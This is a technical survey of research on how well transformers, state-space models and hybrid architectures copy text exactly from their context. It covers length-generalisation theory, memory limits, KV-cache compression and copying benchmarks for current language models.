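The theorem uses as many primes as the chosen maximum length requires, starting from 2. The first ten, from 2 to 29, distinguish more than six billion positions. The largest of these clocks has 29 hours, about 12 degrees apart, so low-precision arithmetic is enough to read it. If *N* is the maximum length, the number of clocks grows in proportion to log *N* / log log *N*, and the number of bits only in proportion to log log *N*.

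This efficiency depends on the assumption that each position has its own exact remainders, which it needs to select the right rotation. Guo and colleagues compute the remainders with simple counters that run outside the network's low-precision arithmetic. These counters depend only on position, so they would be easy to build, but they are an addition to the standard transformer.

### What remains open for models with RoPE

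Most current language models use RoPE without rotated values, and none of these proofs settles whether such models can copy every string at realistic precision. The rounding argument doesn't apply to them because it assumes that distant tokens in a run contribute identically to the totals, while RoPE's rotations keep changing with distance. The two-layer construction by Wen and colleagues supports the possibility of copying, but it needs exact arithmetic and doesn't deal with stopping. Guo and colleagues list as an open problem whether a model that applies position only to attention scores could copy with similar depth and precision if it had the same remainders.

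Deployed models also have dozens of layers, which gives them many more ways to represent position than a two-layer proof considers, but training may not find any of them. In the RoPE construction, Wen and colleagues choose a rotation speed to suit the maximum length and set the weights for the markers by hand. Developers normally fix the rotation speeds before training. Training then adjusts the weights to predict text, which seldom requires counting a long run exactly.

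Wen and colleagues take their two-layer theorem as a sign that training, more than any limit on what the weights could express, leads transformers away from position-based copying. Consistent with this, the small RoPE models that Guo and colleagues trained often miscopied long runs of one letter, even at lengths seen in training.

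## Do models trained on short strings copy longer ones?

Small transformers trained to copy short strings can also copy longer ones if no token repeats, but usually not if the strings are repetitive. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained models from scratch on both kinds of string. When all the tokens in a string were different, models trained on strings of up to 40 tokens copied strings of 50 tokens perfectly. When the strings contained only two symbols, the models failed on strings longer than the ones they had trained on.

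Unfamiliar positions can't explain this failure, because Zhou and colleagues shifted the training examples to random places in the context so that the models trained on every position. The shifting mattered because the models used a learned absolute positional encoding, which gives each position its own list of numbers and adds it to the token there. If a model never trained on position 90, that position's numbers would keep their random starting values.

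### Short programs that work at every length

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the program each task needs. If all the tokens are distinct, an induction head can copy 10 tokens or 10,000 by the same procedure. If there are only two symbols, the current token matches about half the tokens in the source, so the model has to calculate positions instead.

Zhou and colleagues write these programs in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. Each line of a program corresponds to at most one layer, and there are no loops. A RASP-L program can check which of two positions comes first and move to the next or previous position, but it can't add, subtract or divide positions. Position-based copying depends on such arithmetic. They left it out because they expected that a positional encoding that supports it on inputs of 20 tokens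 would not work on inputs of 50.

Their conjecture is that a transformer is likely to extend a task to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can describe how.
3. The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works on the training inputs but fails elsewhere.

The conjecture fitted all seven tasks that Zhou and colleagues tried. Models handled longer strings than they were trained on in the four tasks with short programs (copying distinct tokens, sorting, counting, and finding the most common symbol), but not in repetitive copying, addition or parity. The team then used the conjecture to improve addition, by labelling the digits so that a short program could match them up and having the models write the answer backwards. With these changes, most models trained on more than 40 digits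 added 50-digit numbers perfectly.

However, RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task had no RASP-L program. The evidence that repetitive copying had none was that Zhou and colleagues had not found one.

### A language with a precise definition

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the conjecture into a theorem by using a different language, C-RASP. A C-RASP program is a fixed list of operations, each of which produces a whole number or a true-or-false value at every position in the text. The most important operation is counting:

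count at position *i* = number of positions *j* ≤ *i* where some condition is true

Programs can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". They can use position only to test for a periodic property, such as whether a position is even, or to limit a count to positions within a fixed distance, such as the one just before the current position.

Veitsman and colleagues give a C-RASP program for copying distinct tokens, which is an induction circuit in another form:

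1. At each position, record which token comes just before it.
2. For every pair of tokens *a* and *b*, count the places so far where *b* directly follows *a*.
3. If the current token is *a* and the count for *a* and *b* is at least 1, write *b*.

If the source is 5 8 2 6 and the model has just written 8, the only pair starting with 8 that has a count above zero is 8 2, so the next token is 2. But the list 4 7 9 2 5 7 9 3 contains both 9 2 and 9 3, so after a 9 the program allows either 2 or 3. A longer program could match five tokens instead of one, but that number would not grow with the length of the source.

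The theorem concerns an idealized form of training that picks, for each context length *n*, a transformer that is correct on every input of up to *n*/2 tokens and is almost as simple as possible. Complexity here includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and how strongly attention depends on position alone. If the task has a C-RASP program, then beyond some value of *n*, every transformer picked is also correct on all inputs of up to *n* tokens.

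The penalty on attention by position disfavors position-based copying, which has to attend as far back as the source is long. Huang and colleagues argue that the random starting weights of ordinary transformers create a similar bias. But real training uses only a sample of the possible inputs, and it isn't guaranteed to find a solution close to the simplest.

### Why no C-RASP program copies every string

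Huang and colleagues also proved that no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings. The proof splits a text of 2*N* tokens between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice sees the first half and sends Bob a message. Bob sees the second half and has to work out everything the model computes there.

For a model with the same limits on its use of position as C-RASP, Alice's message needs only *C* log *N* bits, where *C* depends on the model but not on the length. The model can sort the tokens in Alice's half, except those close to the boundary, into only a fixed number of groups. All the tokens in a group get the same attention, so Bob needs only each group's total. Writing down a total of up to a million takes about 20 bits.

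By contrast, deciding whether two strings of *N* bits are equal can require a message of *N* bits. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a three-bit string, and Bob must decide whether they match after Alice sends him only two bits. There are eight possible strings but only four messages, so at least two strings, say 010 and 110, must share a message. If Bob has 010, he receives the same message whether Alice has 010 or 110, so he gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. The argument works for any *N*, because there are 2ᴺ strings and fewer than 2ᴺ messages shorter than *N* bits.

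A model that could copy every string would also let Bob test whether his string equals Alice's. Alice's string serves as the source, and Bob's string goes where the copy should be. At each step, Bob checks whether the model predicts the next token of his string. If the strings are identical, every prediction matches. If they differ, Bob's string is a correct partial copy up to the first difference, so the model predicts Alice's token there and Bob sees a mismatch. He would have decided equality with a message of only *C* log *N* bits, which is impossible for large enough *N*.

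Strings with repeated *n*-grams cause the trouble. For any fixed *n*, a C-RASP program can copy all strings in which no *n*-gram occurs twice. But with *D* possible tokens there are only *D*ⁿ different *n*-grams, so any string much longer than *D*ⁿ tokens must repeat one, and no fixed *n* is enough for strings of every length.

How soon the bound matters depends on *C*. If *C* is 200, Alice can send about 2,000 bits when *N* is 1,000, more than enough for a string of 1,000 bits. When *N* is a million, she can send only about 4,000 bits, too few for a string of a million bits. The bound is compatible with the two-layer designs that copy every string up to a maximum length, because those designs need larger weights, or more heads and more precise arithmetic, as the maximum grows. There is no reason to expect training that favours simple solutions to produce this extra capacity before longer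 strings appear in the training data.

Huang and colleagues prove only that, on a task without a C-RASP program, a model must eventually fail if the test strings become long enough relative to its training strings. It might still handle strings twice as long as those it trained on.

### Testing the predictions

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens. The models could copy distinct tokens at lengths of 101 to 150, but had difficulty when tokens repeated. The team also tested 17 simple formal languages. They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exist for the rest. The models generalized to longer inputs on those 13 but not on the other four.

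The formal results cover only models with absolute positional encodings or none, so the evidence for RoPE is experimental. Veitsman and colleagues trained small RoPE models on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tested them on inputs of up to 150, and found that C-RASP predicted which retrieval and copying tasks would generalize to the longer inputs. However, RoPE models trained to copy whole strings of distinct tokens did not generalize perfectly, although models with absolute encodings did. RoPE models trained only to find the token after a given one did generalize, and running such a model repeatedly produced correct copies. RoPE weights that can copy the longer strings therefore exist, but training directly on copying did not produce them.

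The same team tested whether pretraining removes the limit. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and absolute encodings on 50,000 copying examples. The source and copy together had up to 100 characters in training and 101 to 200 in the test, so the longest test sources had about 100 characters. The model still copied longer strings of distinct characters perfectly, both forwards and in reverse. Its accuracy fell on longer strings when characters repeated, even though it had fitted the training examples almost exactly.

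This is useful evidence because GPT-2 had already seen a lot of ordinary text, including repeated phrases. But it comes from a single model that is small by current standards and doesn't use RoPE.

### Why long random strings are an easier test

Jelassi and colleagues got much better results when they trained transformers on random strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. With Hard-ALiBi, the encoding designed for *n*-gram lookup, the model copied almost perfectly even at 1,000 letters, which was longer than any context it had seen in training. Accuracy declined with ALiBi and NoPE, and was much worse with RoPE. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that longer inputs change RoPE's rotations more than they change ALiBi's penalties.

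The success with Hard-ALiBi is consistent with the theory, because long runs rarely repeat in random text. In a random string of 1,000 letters, the chance that some five-letter run occurs twice is about 4%, so a model that matches five letters at a time, as this one appears to do, would copy about 96% of such strings. The experiment shows that context-based copying can work on strings 20 times as long as those in training, but it doesn't test copying by position.

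### Training on repetitive strings

Training only on random strings does little to make a model learn anything better than *n*-gram lookup. The third condition of the RASP-L conjecture concerns this situation, in which a simpler program fits the training data but fails elsewhere. More repetitive training data might therefore help.

Wen and colleagues tested this with strings of 1 to 100 binary symbols and models of up to 12 layers, using RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE and a hybrid of RoPE and NoPE. Models trained on strings in which both symbols were equally likely copied other such strings perfectly, but did poorly on strings in which one symbol was much more common. Those strings are far more repetitive. If one symbol has a 95% chance at each position, a given stretch of 20 positions has a 36% chance of containing only that symbol. If the chance is 50%, this happens in about one in a million stretches.

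The researchers then trained models on unbalanced strings, in which the chance of a given symbol ranged from 5% to 95%. With enough training, these models copied every type of string in the study almost perfectly, up to the training length. This included a highly repetitive type that they had not trained on, so the more varied data had removed the weakness on repetitive strings. None of the four encodings generalized to longer strings, but the researchers' own 2D-RoPE did.

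Guo and colleagues trained on much longer strings, up to 2,000 letters, most of them repetitive. Of the training strings, 80% consisted of runs of repeated letters, 10% were a single letter throughout, and 10% were random. The table shows the average share of strings just short of 2,000 letters that were copied exactly, including the end marker. In the middle column, runs average about 100 letters.

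| Positional encoding | Random letters | Runs of repeated letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.049 |
| RoPE | 0.972 | 0.809 | 0.257 |
| ALiBi | 0.997 | 0.927 | 0.122 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 1.000 | 0.215 | 0.056 |
| Sinusoidal (a fixed absolute encoding) | 0.969 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| VO-rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every standard encoding averaged below 0.26 on strings of one repeated letter, even though these lengths were within the training range and there are only 26 such strings at each length. Hard-ALiBi scored best of these encodings on random strings but copied only about a fifth of the strings with long runs, as expected from *n*-gram lookup. RoPE's average of 0.257 is imprecise because its three training runs differed widely.

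Models using VO-rotation, which encodes position in the values that attention retrieves, made no errors at any tested length up to 2,000 in any of three training runs. They had two layers instead of six and were half as wide, so their advantage didn't come from size. But the training budgets also differed, so the advantage may not come from the encoding alone.

The VO-rotation models copied strings well beyond their training lengths, up to a sharp limit. Their average accuracy was at least 0.98 on all three types of string between 2,008 and 5,000 letters. At 5,008 letters, just past the 5,005-token limit set by their four periods, accuracy fell to 0.0035 on random strings and 0.25 on strings with long runs. It was close to zero for longer strings.

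Strings of a single repeated letter scored 0.03, 0.73 and 0.91 at length 5,008 in the three training runs. Since all the letters are the same, taking one from the wrong position does no harm, so these copies fail only if the model confuses a letter with the marker at the end of the source.

The models thus learned a position-based method when their architecture gave them suitable information about position, and the method worked for as many positions as that information could distinguish.

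### How long do the training strings need to be?

The theorem by Huang and colleagues guarantees success once the training length is large enough, but doesn't specify how large. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first estimates for the same idealized kind of model.

Their proofs replace a long string with a short one that has nearly the same effect on the model. Suppose a model's output depends only on the share of 7s in the text. Then a million tokens, 30% of them 7s, have the same effect as ten tokens with three 7s. If two models agree on all short strings, they must also agree on the long strings that the short ones can replace. Matching a share of 30.1% exactly takes 1,000 tokens, so greater accuracy requires longer training strings.

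For models with one layer, a sufficient training length is proportional to the larger of two quantities:

2^(*p*/*γ*) and *L*²*Δ*⁷*S*⁶*τ*² / *ε*²

Here *p* is the number of bits of precision, *γ* is the smallest gap between different attention scores, and *L* measures the size of the weights. *Δ* is the period of the positional encoding, *S* is the number of possible tokens, *τ* is how far back the model can use exact distances, and *ε* is the permitted error. Doubling *S* multiplies the second quantity by 64. Because these are upper bounds, much shorter strings may be enough in practice.

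The result for two-layer models is more relevant to copying because it covers a generalized induction head, which matches the last *k* tokens and predicts what followed them earlier. Izzo and colleagues calculate, partly heuristically, that a training length of (1/*ε*) raised to a power proportional to *k*² is enough. In their experiments with small two-layer models, the error on long strings levelled off at a lower value after training on longer strings and at a higher value for larger *k*.

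These bounds apply to copying by *n*-gram lookup with a fixed *n*. There is no such bound for copying every string, because the idealized model can't do that. Izzo and colleagues leave deeper models and the effect of other positional encodings for future work.

### Do long training contexts make the question moot?

If a model was trained on very long contexts, most texts that people ask it to copy will be shorter than its training inputs. Its behavior on longer texts might then matter little in practice, a possibility that Veitsman and colleagues raise but leave open.

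After training on unbalanced strings, Wen and colleagues' small models copied almost perfectly within the training range. The theoretical limit concerns strings whose length grows without bound, and none of the proofs shows at what length it would begin to affect a large model with many layers. That length could be greater than any context people use.

But a long training context doesn't guarantee good copying within it. The standard models that Guo and colleagues trained failed on strings of one repeated letter at lengths seen in training, even though such strings made up a tenth of the training data. Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, still made copying errors after Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on unbalanced binary strings.

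Training on long documents also does not guarantee practice at copying long strings. A document of 100,000 tokens may contain no exact repetition longer than a sentence. Long copies of repetitive text are probably even rarer than other long copies. A shortage of long copies in the training data could be another reason the frontier models that Wen and colleagues tested copied longer strings less accurately, even at lengths far below their context windows.

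## Do models with a fixed-size memory copy worse?

A transformer can look back at any token of the source while it copies, because every layer stores a key and a value for each token. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text. *KVFetch* (Dong, 2026) reports that the cache for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, takes up 896 MiB at about 16,000 tokens. That is 56 KiB per token, although two or three bytes are enough to identify the token.

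Some other architectures avoid this cost by keeping a memory of constant size. A state-space model such as Mamba reads one token at a time and updates a fixed set of numbers, its state:

new state = *A* × (old state) + *B* × (current token)

*A* controls how much of the old state the model keeps, and *B* controls how much of the new token it adds. In Mamba, both depend on the current token, so the model can in principle store a phone number and ignore the filler around it. LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, also carry a fixed-size state from token to token.

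Linear attention has keys, values and queries like a transformer, but leaves out the softmax. This lets the model add all its keys and values into a single grid of numbers instead of storing them separately. The entries overlap in the grid, so looking up one value also returns some of the other values with similar keys. DeltaNet, a later version, reduces the overlap by erasing what the grid holds under a key before writing a new value there.

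### How much a fixed state can hold

Jelassi and colleagues proved a limit on copying that applies to all these models, however many parameters they have. Once the model has read the source, its state contains everything it still knows about it. If two sources leave the model in the same state, it writes the same output for both, and at least one copy is wrong. A model with *S* possible states can therefore copy at most *S* different strings correctly. With *D* possible tokens, there are *D*ᴸ strings of length *L*, so:

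share of strings copied correctly ≤ *S* / *D*ᴸ

For example, a state of 10 bits has 1,024 possible values, but there are 17,576 three-letter strings, so a model with this state can copy at most 5.8% of them.

A more realistic state might contain 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each, or 32,000 bits. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the state can store about 2,050 tokens. If the strings are just one token longer, at 2,051 tokens, the model can copy fewer than one in 40,000 of the possible strings of that length.

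Most of those strings are random nonsense, and the limit is much looser for texts that can be described briefly. A model could store 5,000 zeros as one symbol and a count. In principle, a fixed-memory model could do well on the repetitive text that *n*-gram lookup fails to copy. Jelassi and colleagues tested only random strings and natural text, so their experiments don't show whether trained models do this.

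### Learning to copy with a fixed state

Trained models with a fixed-size memory fall well short of the limit set by their memory size. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformers. An LSTM with 40 million parameters, the largest they managed to train, never learned to copy strings of that length. Lack of space doesn't explain Mamba's slow learning, because it still needed 100 times as much data when its state was large enough to hold the whole input.

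Mamba and the LSTM learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly, but their accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately on longer strings, while the transformers' did not. Again, the memory limit is not the reason, since a random string of 100 letters contains 470 bits, which would fit into fifteen 32-bit numbers.

The fixed-memory models did poorly when they read a long string, then an *n*-gram from it, and had to write what followed that *n*-gram in the string. They were perfect when the *n*-gram came first, which meant they only had to find it in the string and store the next few tokens. In that version, they also beat transformers with NoPE and ALiBi.

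### Predictable text takes less room

Jelassi and colleagues also compared pretrained Pythia transformers with pretrained Mamba models. Both were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, and Mamba was slightly better at predicting that text. They gave each model two copies of a passage from C4, a collection of web pages, followed by the passage's first word, and checked whether it wrote a perfect third copy. The smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, did much better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion.

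When the researchers shuffled the words of each passage, both kinds of model copied less accurately, but Mamba's accuracy fell more. The largest Mamba model did not copy any of the shuffled 300-token passages correctly.

Shuffling keeps the words but removes the patterns that make text compressible. After "the United States of", a model hardly needs to store "America", because it can predict the word again when copying. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained a small transformer whose average loss on most tokens of web text was about 3.4 bits per token. A random token from the same vocabulary takes 15 bits. An ideal fixed-memory model could therefore hold about four times as much ordinary text as random text, and its copying would depend on how predictable the content was. But transformers, which have room for every token, also did worse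 on shuffled text, so compression can't be the whole explanation.

The gap also appeared when the models had to copy only one item. Given a phone book and a name, the smallest Pythia model found the right number more often than the largest Mamba model once the book had 70 or more entries.

Larger models had the same problem. For *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained models with 8 billion parameters. Their transformer was almost perfect on phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, its full training length, while Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 began to make mistakes after about 500. The wrong answers usually had several correct digits in the right places, which the researchers call "fuzzy memory". Such errors are harder to notice than random numbers.

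### Why knowing the question in advance doesn't fix it

Naming the person before showing Mamba the phone book helped in tests by Waleffe and colleagues, but accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens. A lack of space probably isn't the whole explanation, since the model needed to keep only one number.

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) traced this failure to Mamba-2's gates, which set how strongly each token changes the state. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. They then removed the label but gave the digits of the target number the gate values from the labelled run, and accuracy rose almost to the labelled level. Opening the same gates even wider made accuracy nearly perfect.

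The gates open too late because each layer sets them from its own representation of the current token. Without the label, the model takes nearly ten layers to identify the relevant entry, and the gates respond only some layers later. By then, earlier layers that matter for retrieval have already processed the number without storing it.

Jelassi and colleagues trained small models on a similar task, with the *n*-gram first, and the models solved it perfectly. So fixed-memory models can learn to filter their input this way, at least on a simple task, but they don't seem to learn it reliably from ordinary pretraining.

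### Newer models can hold more than they normally use

Lindqvist and Orvieto reached a similar conclusion about copying. They first trained single layers of several linear-attention designs to copy random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. The number of tokens a layer copied correctly grew in proportion to the size of its state, at about one token for every 30 numbers in the state. Each token carries 12 bits, and thirty 32-bit numbers can hold 960 bits, so the layers stored about an eightieth of what the counting limit allows.

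A fixed-size memory can still hold a lot of text. When copying random tokens, a single layer with the state size the researchers used in their language models correctly predicted about 3,700 of 4,096. These scores come from teacher forcing, which supplies the correct preceding tokens at every step, so one mistake can't cause later ones.

Complete language models used little of this capacity after ordinary training. When copying a source of 2,048 tokens, a transformer with about 340 million parameters predicted 95.4% of the copied tokens correctly, while a DeltaNet model of about the same size predicted 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50%, roughly what it scored without seeing the source. The transformer fell to 33% because the copy ran past the longest context it had trained on.

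Fine-tuning on copying raised DeltaNet to 99.8% at 4,096 tokens and the transformer to 100%. The difference is larger if only exact copies count, because 99.8% means about eight errors per copy. The transformer did worse on longer sources, scoring 3% at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet still scored 62% at 16,384. Jelassi and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 2024. The transformer here used RoPE, which was also the weakest position encoding on long strings in their experiments.

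The fine-tuning made DeltaNet worse at predicting text without a source, with accuracy falling from 49.4% to 22.4%. Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that ordinary training doesn't reward recall enough for models to learn it. In their sample of web text, only 1.7% of tokens were the second in a rare pair that had already occurred in the same context.

### How much full attention is enough?

Many developers now build hybrids, which combine fixed-memory layers with a few full-attention layers. Waleffe and colleagues trained one with 8 billion parameters and 56 layers. Only 28 of the layers move information between positions, and four of those use attention. After training on contexts of 4,096 tokens, the hybrid looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of up to 5,500 tokens. A version trained further on contexts of 128,000 tokens was perfect up to that length and beyond.

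In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with six kinds of linear attention, varying the proportion of full-attention layers. At 1.3 billion parameters, models with no full attention scored about 0.1 to 0.35 on RULER, a set of tests of long-context retrieval and related skills, while a transformer scored about 0.42. With one full-attention layer for every three linear ones, most designs came close to the transformer's score or passed it. General language scores hardly changed with the ratio, so a developer who looked only at those could choose too little full attention without noticing.

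A hybrid model can keep well-chosen individual attention heads instead of whole attention layers. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) switched off each head of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in turn to see which mattered for looking up values. They then converted the model into a hybrid that kept only the most important heads.

| Attention heads kept, out of 512 | Values looked up correctly |
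|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% |
| 5 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 20 | 99.3% |

On a harder test, extracting facts from web pages, the hybrid with ten heads scored 71.1% and the original model 78.6%. All three studies tested retrieval of short items, so they don't show how much attention a hybrid needs to copy long documents exactly.

In a trained hybrid model, exact retrieval seems to depend entirely on the attention layers. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B by giving them a short list or dictionary, then erasing either the KV cache or the recurrent state before asking about the entries. The models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy with only the cache, but scored zero with only the recurrent state, even on very short lists.

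Erasing half of a model's memory could have broken the model, so the researchers also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer gave the value from the first context in the language requested by the second. The recurrent state retains something about the words in a list, but not which words they were. With only that state, the models often accepted "sleep" as part of a list that contained "bed", "pillow" and "dream" but not "sleep".

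### Transformers that discard part of their memory

Transformers don't always keep a full record of the text. Some use windowed attention, in which each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. If the source is longer than the window, the model can't attend directly to the tokens it needs to copy, though later layers can relay some information from further back. If every layer has a window, the total memory is constant and the counting limit applies. Waleffe and colleagues cite a similar result for Griffin, a hybrid with windowed attention, which was almost perfect at retrieval up to the size of its window.

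Other systems shrink the cache after the model has read the prompt, usually by scoring the entries and deleting those that seem least relevant. Dong tested how this affects copying by hiding a long random identifier in about 16,000 tokens of text and asking Qwen2.5-7B to reproduce it. With the full cache, the model succeeded 99.2% of the time. The table shows its success rate with AdaKV, which deletes low-scoring entries; MomentKV, which also keeps summary statistics about the entries it deletes; and Dong's method, KVFetch.

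| Share of the cache kept | AdaKV | MomentKV | KVFetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 2.4% | 8.0% | 92.0% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 92.0% |

Here too, the memory is large enough. A fifth of the cache is 179 MiB, while a plain list of all 16,000 tokens would take less than 50 kilobytes. Copying fails because the scoring tends to keep the start of an identifier, which looks relevant to the question, and delete the digits after it. With one of the stronger deletion methods, the model correctly copied an average of about 11 of the identifier's 31 tokens before its first error.

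KVFetch moves some of the deleted entries to a small, low-precision store. When attention starts to advance steadily through the source, which suggests that the model is copying, KVFetch brings back the entries that come next. The method can't help if the model never finds the start of the passage it needs to copy.

Deletion also affects some parts of a prompt more than others. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) reports that when a prompt contains several instructions, common methods delete far more of some instructions than of others. *KVzip* (2025) chooses which entries to keep by prompting the model to copy the text, using the words "Repeat the previous context". KVFetch saves only runs of rare tokens, such as the digits of an identifier, so it would not protect a contract clause made up of common words, even if the user needed it word for word.

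## How often do current models miscopy text in their context?

In recent tests, the strongest models copied random characters almost perfectly, and good open models did the same with ordinary prose. But every frontier model that Wen and colleagues tested often failed to copy long, repetitive text. Scores on practical tasks, such as quoting clauses from a contract, are often low too, but those tasks also require a model to choose the right passage and format it correctly.

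### Random strings and ordinary prose

In one of the simplest tests, Guo and colleagues put a string of lowercase letters between a dollar sign and a full stop and told the model to output only the string. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 each received 50 random strings at each of five lengths, from 30 to 3,000 characters, and copied them almost flawlessly. But 50 strings per length are too few to show that errors are very rare, because a model that miscopied one string in 20 would still get all 50 right about 8% of the time.

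A larger test gave a similar result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Zhang and colleagues generated 250 imitation private keys, which are long, multi-line blocks of mixed-case letters, digits and symbols. DeepSeek V4 Pro reproduced all but two. GPT-4.1-nano reproduced 81%, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 78%, and three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters between 43% and 67%. The paper lists GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as frontier models, but both are small, cheap members of their families, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models from OpenAI and Google.

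If a key takes up 1,000 tokens and errors are independent, even a score of 81% implies only about one error in 5,000 tokens.

Veitsman and colleagues asked Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to copy passages of ordinary text from research papers published in April 2025. All the copies were perfect. The papers were newer than the models, so the models can't have memorized them during training.

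The same models did make mistakes when copying short paragraphs of random lorem ipsum, nearly always starting after a token with several possible successors. Some errors were brief, but others were long insertions, and in some of these the model never resumed copying the source. Veitsman and colleagues did not report how often errors occurred.

### Long runs and repeating patterns

Guo and colleagues also gave their models two kinds of repetitive string. Some were made of single-letter blocks averaging about 100 letters, and others repeated one letter throughout. On long strings of either kind, models that had copied random letters almost perfectly would often write far too much or stop early.

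Qwen3.5 returned an empty answer for 69 of its 250 single-letter strings and 43 of its 250 block strings, but never for a random string. It therefore failed on about 28% of the single-letter strings and 17% of the block strings, before counting wrong copies. Guo and colleagues do not explain the empty answers, which may come from the software that serves the model.

The single-letter results also depend on fewer distinct cases than trials. Only 26 such strings exist at each length, so 50 random draws include about 22 different ones. Guo and colleagues ran three of the four models at temperature 0, where a model usually gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the duplicates add little information.

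In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus on strings made from two different symbols. The strings were 128 to 4,095 symbols long, with 50 in each of five length ranges. The researchers built one set by repeatedly taking a string, adding a random symbol, and then adding the whole string again. Starting from 0, adding a 1 gives 010, and then adding a 0 gives 0100010. After several more rounds, the string contains long stretches that occur many times with different symbols after them. In a second set, each symbol had a 95% chance of being an a and was otherwise a b.

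Every model failed on a substantial share of the strings. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. Neither context windows nor output limits explain the failures. The strings were far shorter than the models' context windows, and on the recursive strings, the lowest output limit was 8,192 tokens, twice what the longest correct answer needed.

Wen and colleagues found similar failures on a task closer to ordinary work. They simulated readings from a swinging pendulum, a pulse train and seven other repeating signals, and asked the models to rewrite 200 to 500 readings as a Python list. All the models made frequent errors, and they made more errors on longer lists.

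Each simulated signal repeats exactly every 2 to 10 readings, so a list of 500 readings with a cycle of ten contains the same ten numbers 50 times. A model can usually find the next number by matching the last few readings. The main difficulty, as with a run of identical tokens, is stopping in the right place, because an answer with 49 or 51 cycles looks just like a correct one. Real sensor readings usually contain some noise, which breaks up the repetition, so models may copy them more accurately.

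To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, Wen and colleagues ran another test that kept the length at 1,000 symbols and varied only the repetition. They repeated a block of four to ten symbols, then flipped each symbol with a fixed probability. With four-symbol blocks, about 92% of the blocks stay intact when the chance of a flip is 2%, and about 32% when it is 25%.

At every block length, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied less accurately when more blocks were intact. Context-based copying predicts this result, but a model that continued the regular pattern would also fail, because it would overwrite the few flipped symbols. Exact-match scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

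Accuracy can also depend sharply on the kind of repetition. Wen and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter RoPE model on web text, then fine-tuned it on unbalanced binary strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. At that length, it correctly copied 99.6% of unbalanced strings but 21.6% of recursive ones. At about 2,000 symbols, it copied 26.8% of unbalanced strings and 8.7% of recursive ones, and at about 4,000 it copied none of either kind.

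### Contracts, articles and code

Zhang and colleagues also tested copying as part of three practical tasks. The table shows exact-match scores on these tasks and on the random keys. For the three open models, the second figure is the score after fine-tuning on the same kind of task.

| Model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7% → 90.1% | 68.3% → 84.8% | 54.1% → 97.4% | 53.6% → 56.0% |
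| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% → 96.5% | 77.2% → 94.5% | 80.3% → 97.8% | 67.2% → 90.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 19.1% → 98.6% | 41.4% → 92.4% | 96.1% → 99.6% | 42.8% → 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.3% | 80.0% | 65.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 41.8% | 80.0% | 90.8% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.0% | 77.2% | 97.4% | 99.2% |

The models scored lowest on contracts. The three open models averaged 13.7% before fine-tuning, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 79 of 141 items right. But DeepSeek V4 Pro copied almost all the random keys, which have no meaning to help it, so trouble reproducing characters probably isn't the main reason it failed on contracts.

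The contract task requires much more than copying. The model receives part of a contract and a list of clause headings. It must find each clause, decide where it ends, include its heading and numbering, and put the results into a JSON object, a format that programs can read. JSON also writes some characters differently, such as a line break, which becomes a backslash followed by the letter n. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the open models to continuations that occur in the source, the models scored zero on contracts, because a correct answer doesn't match the source character for character.

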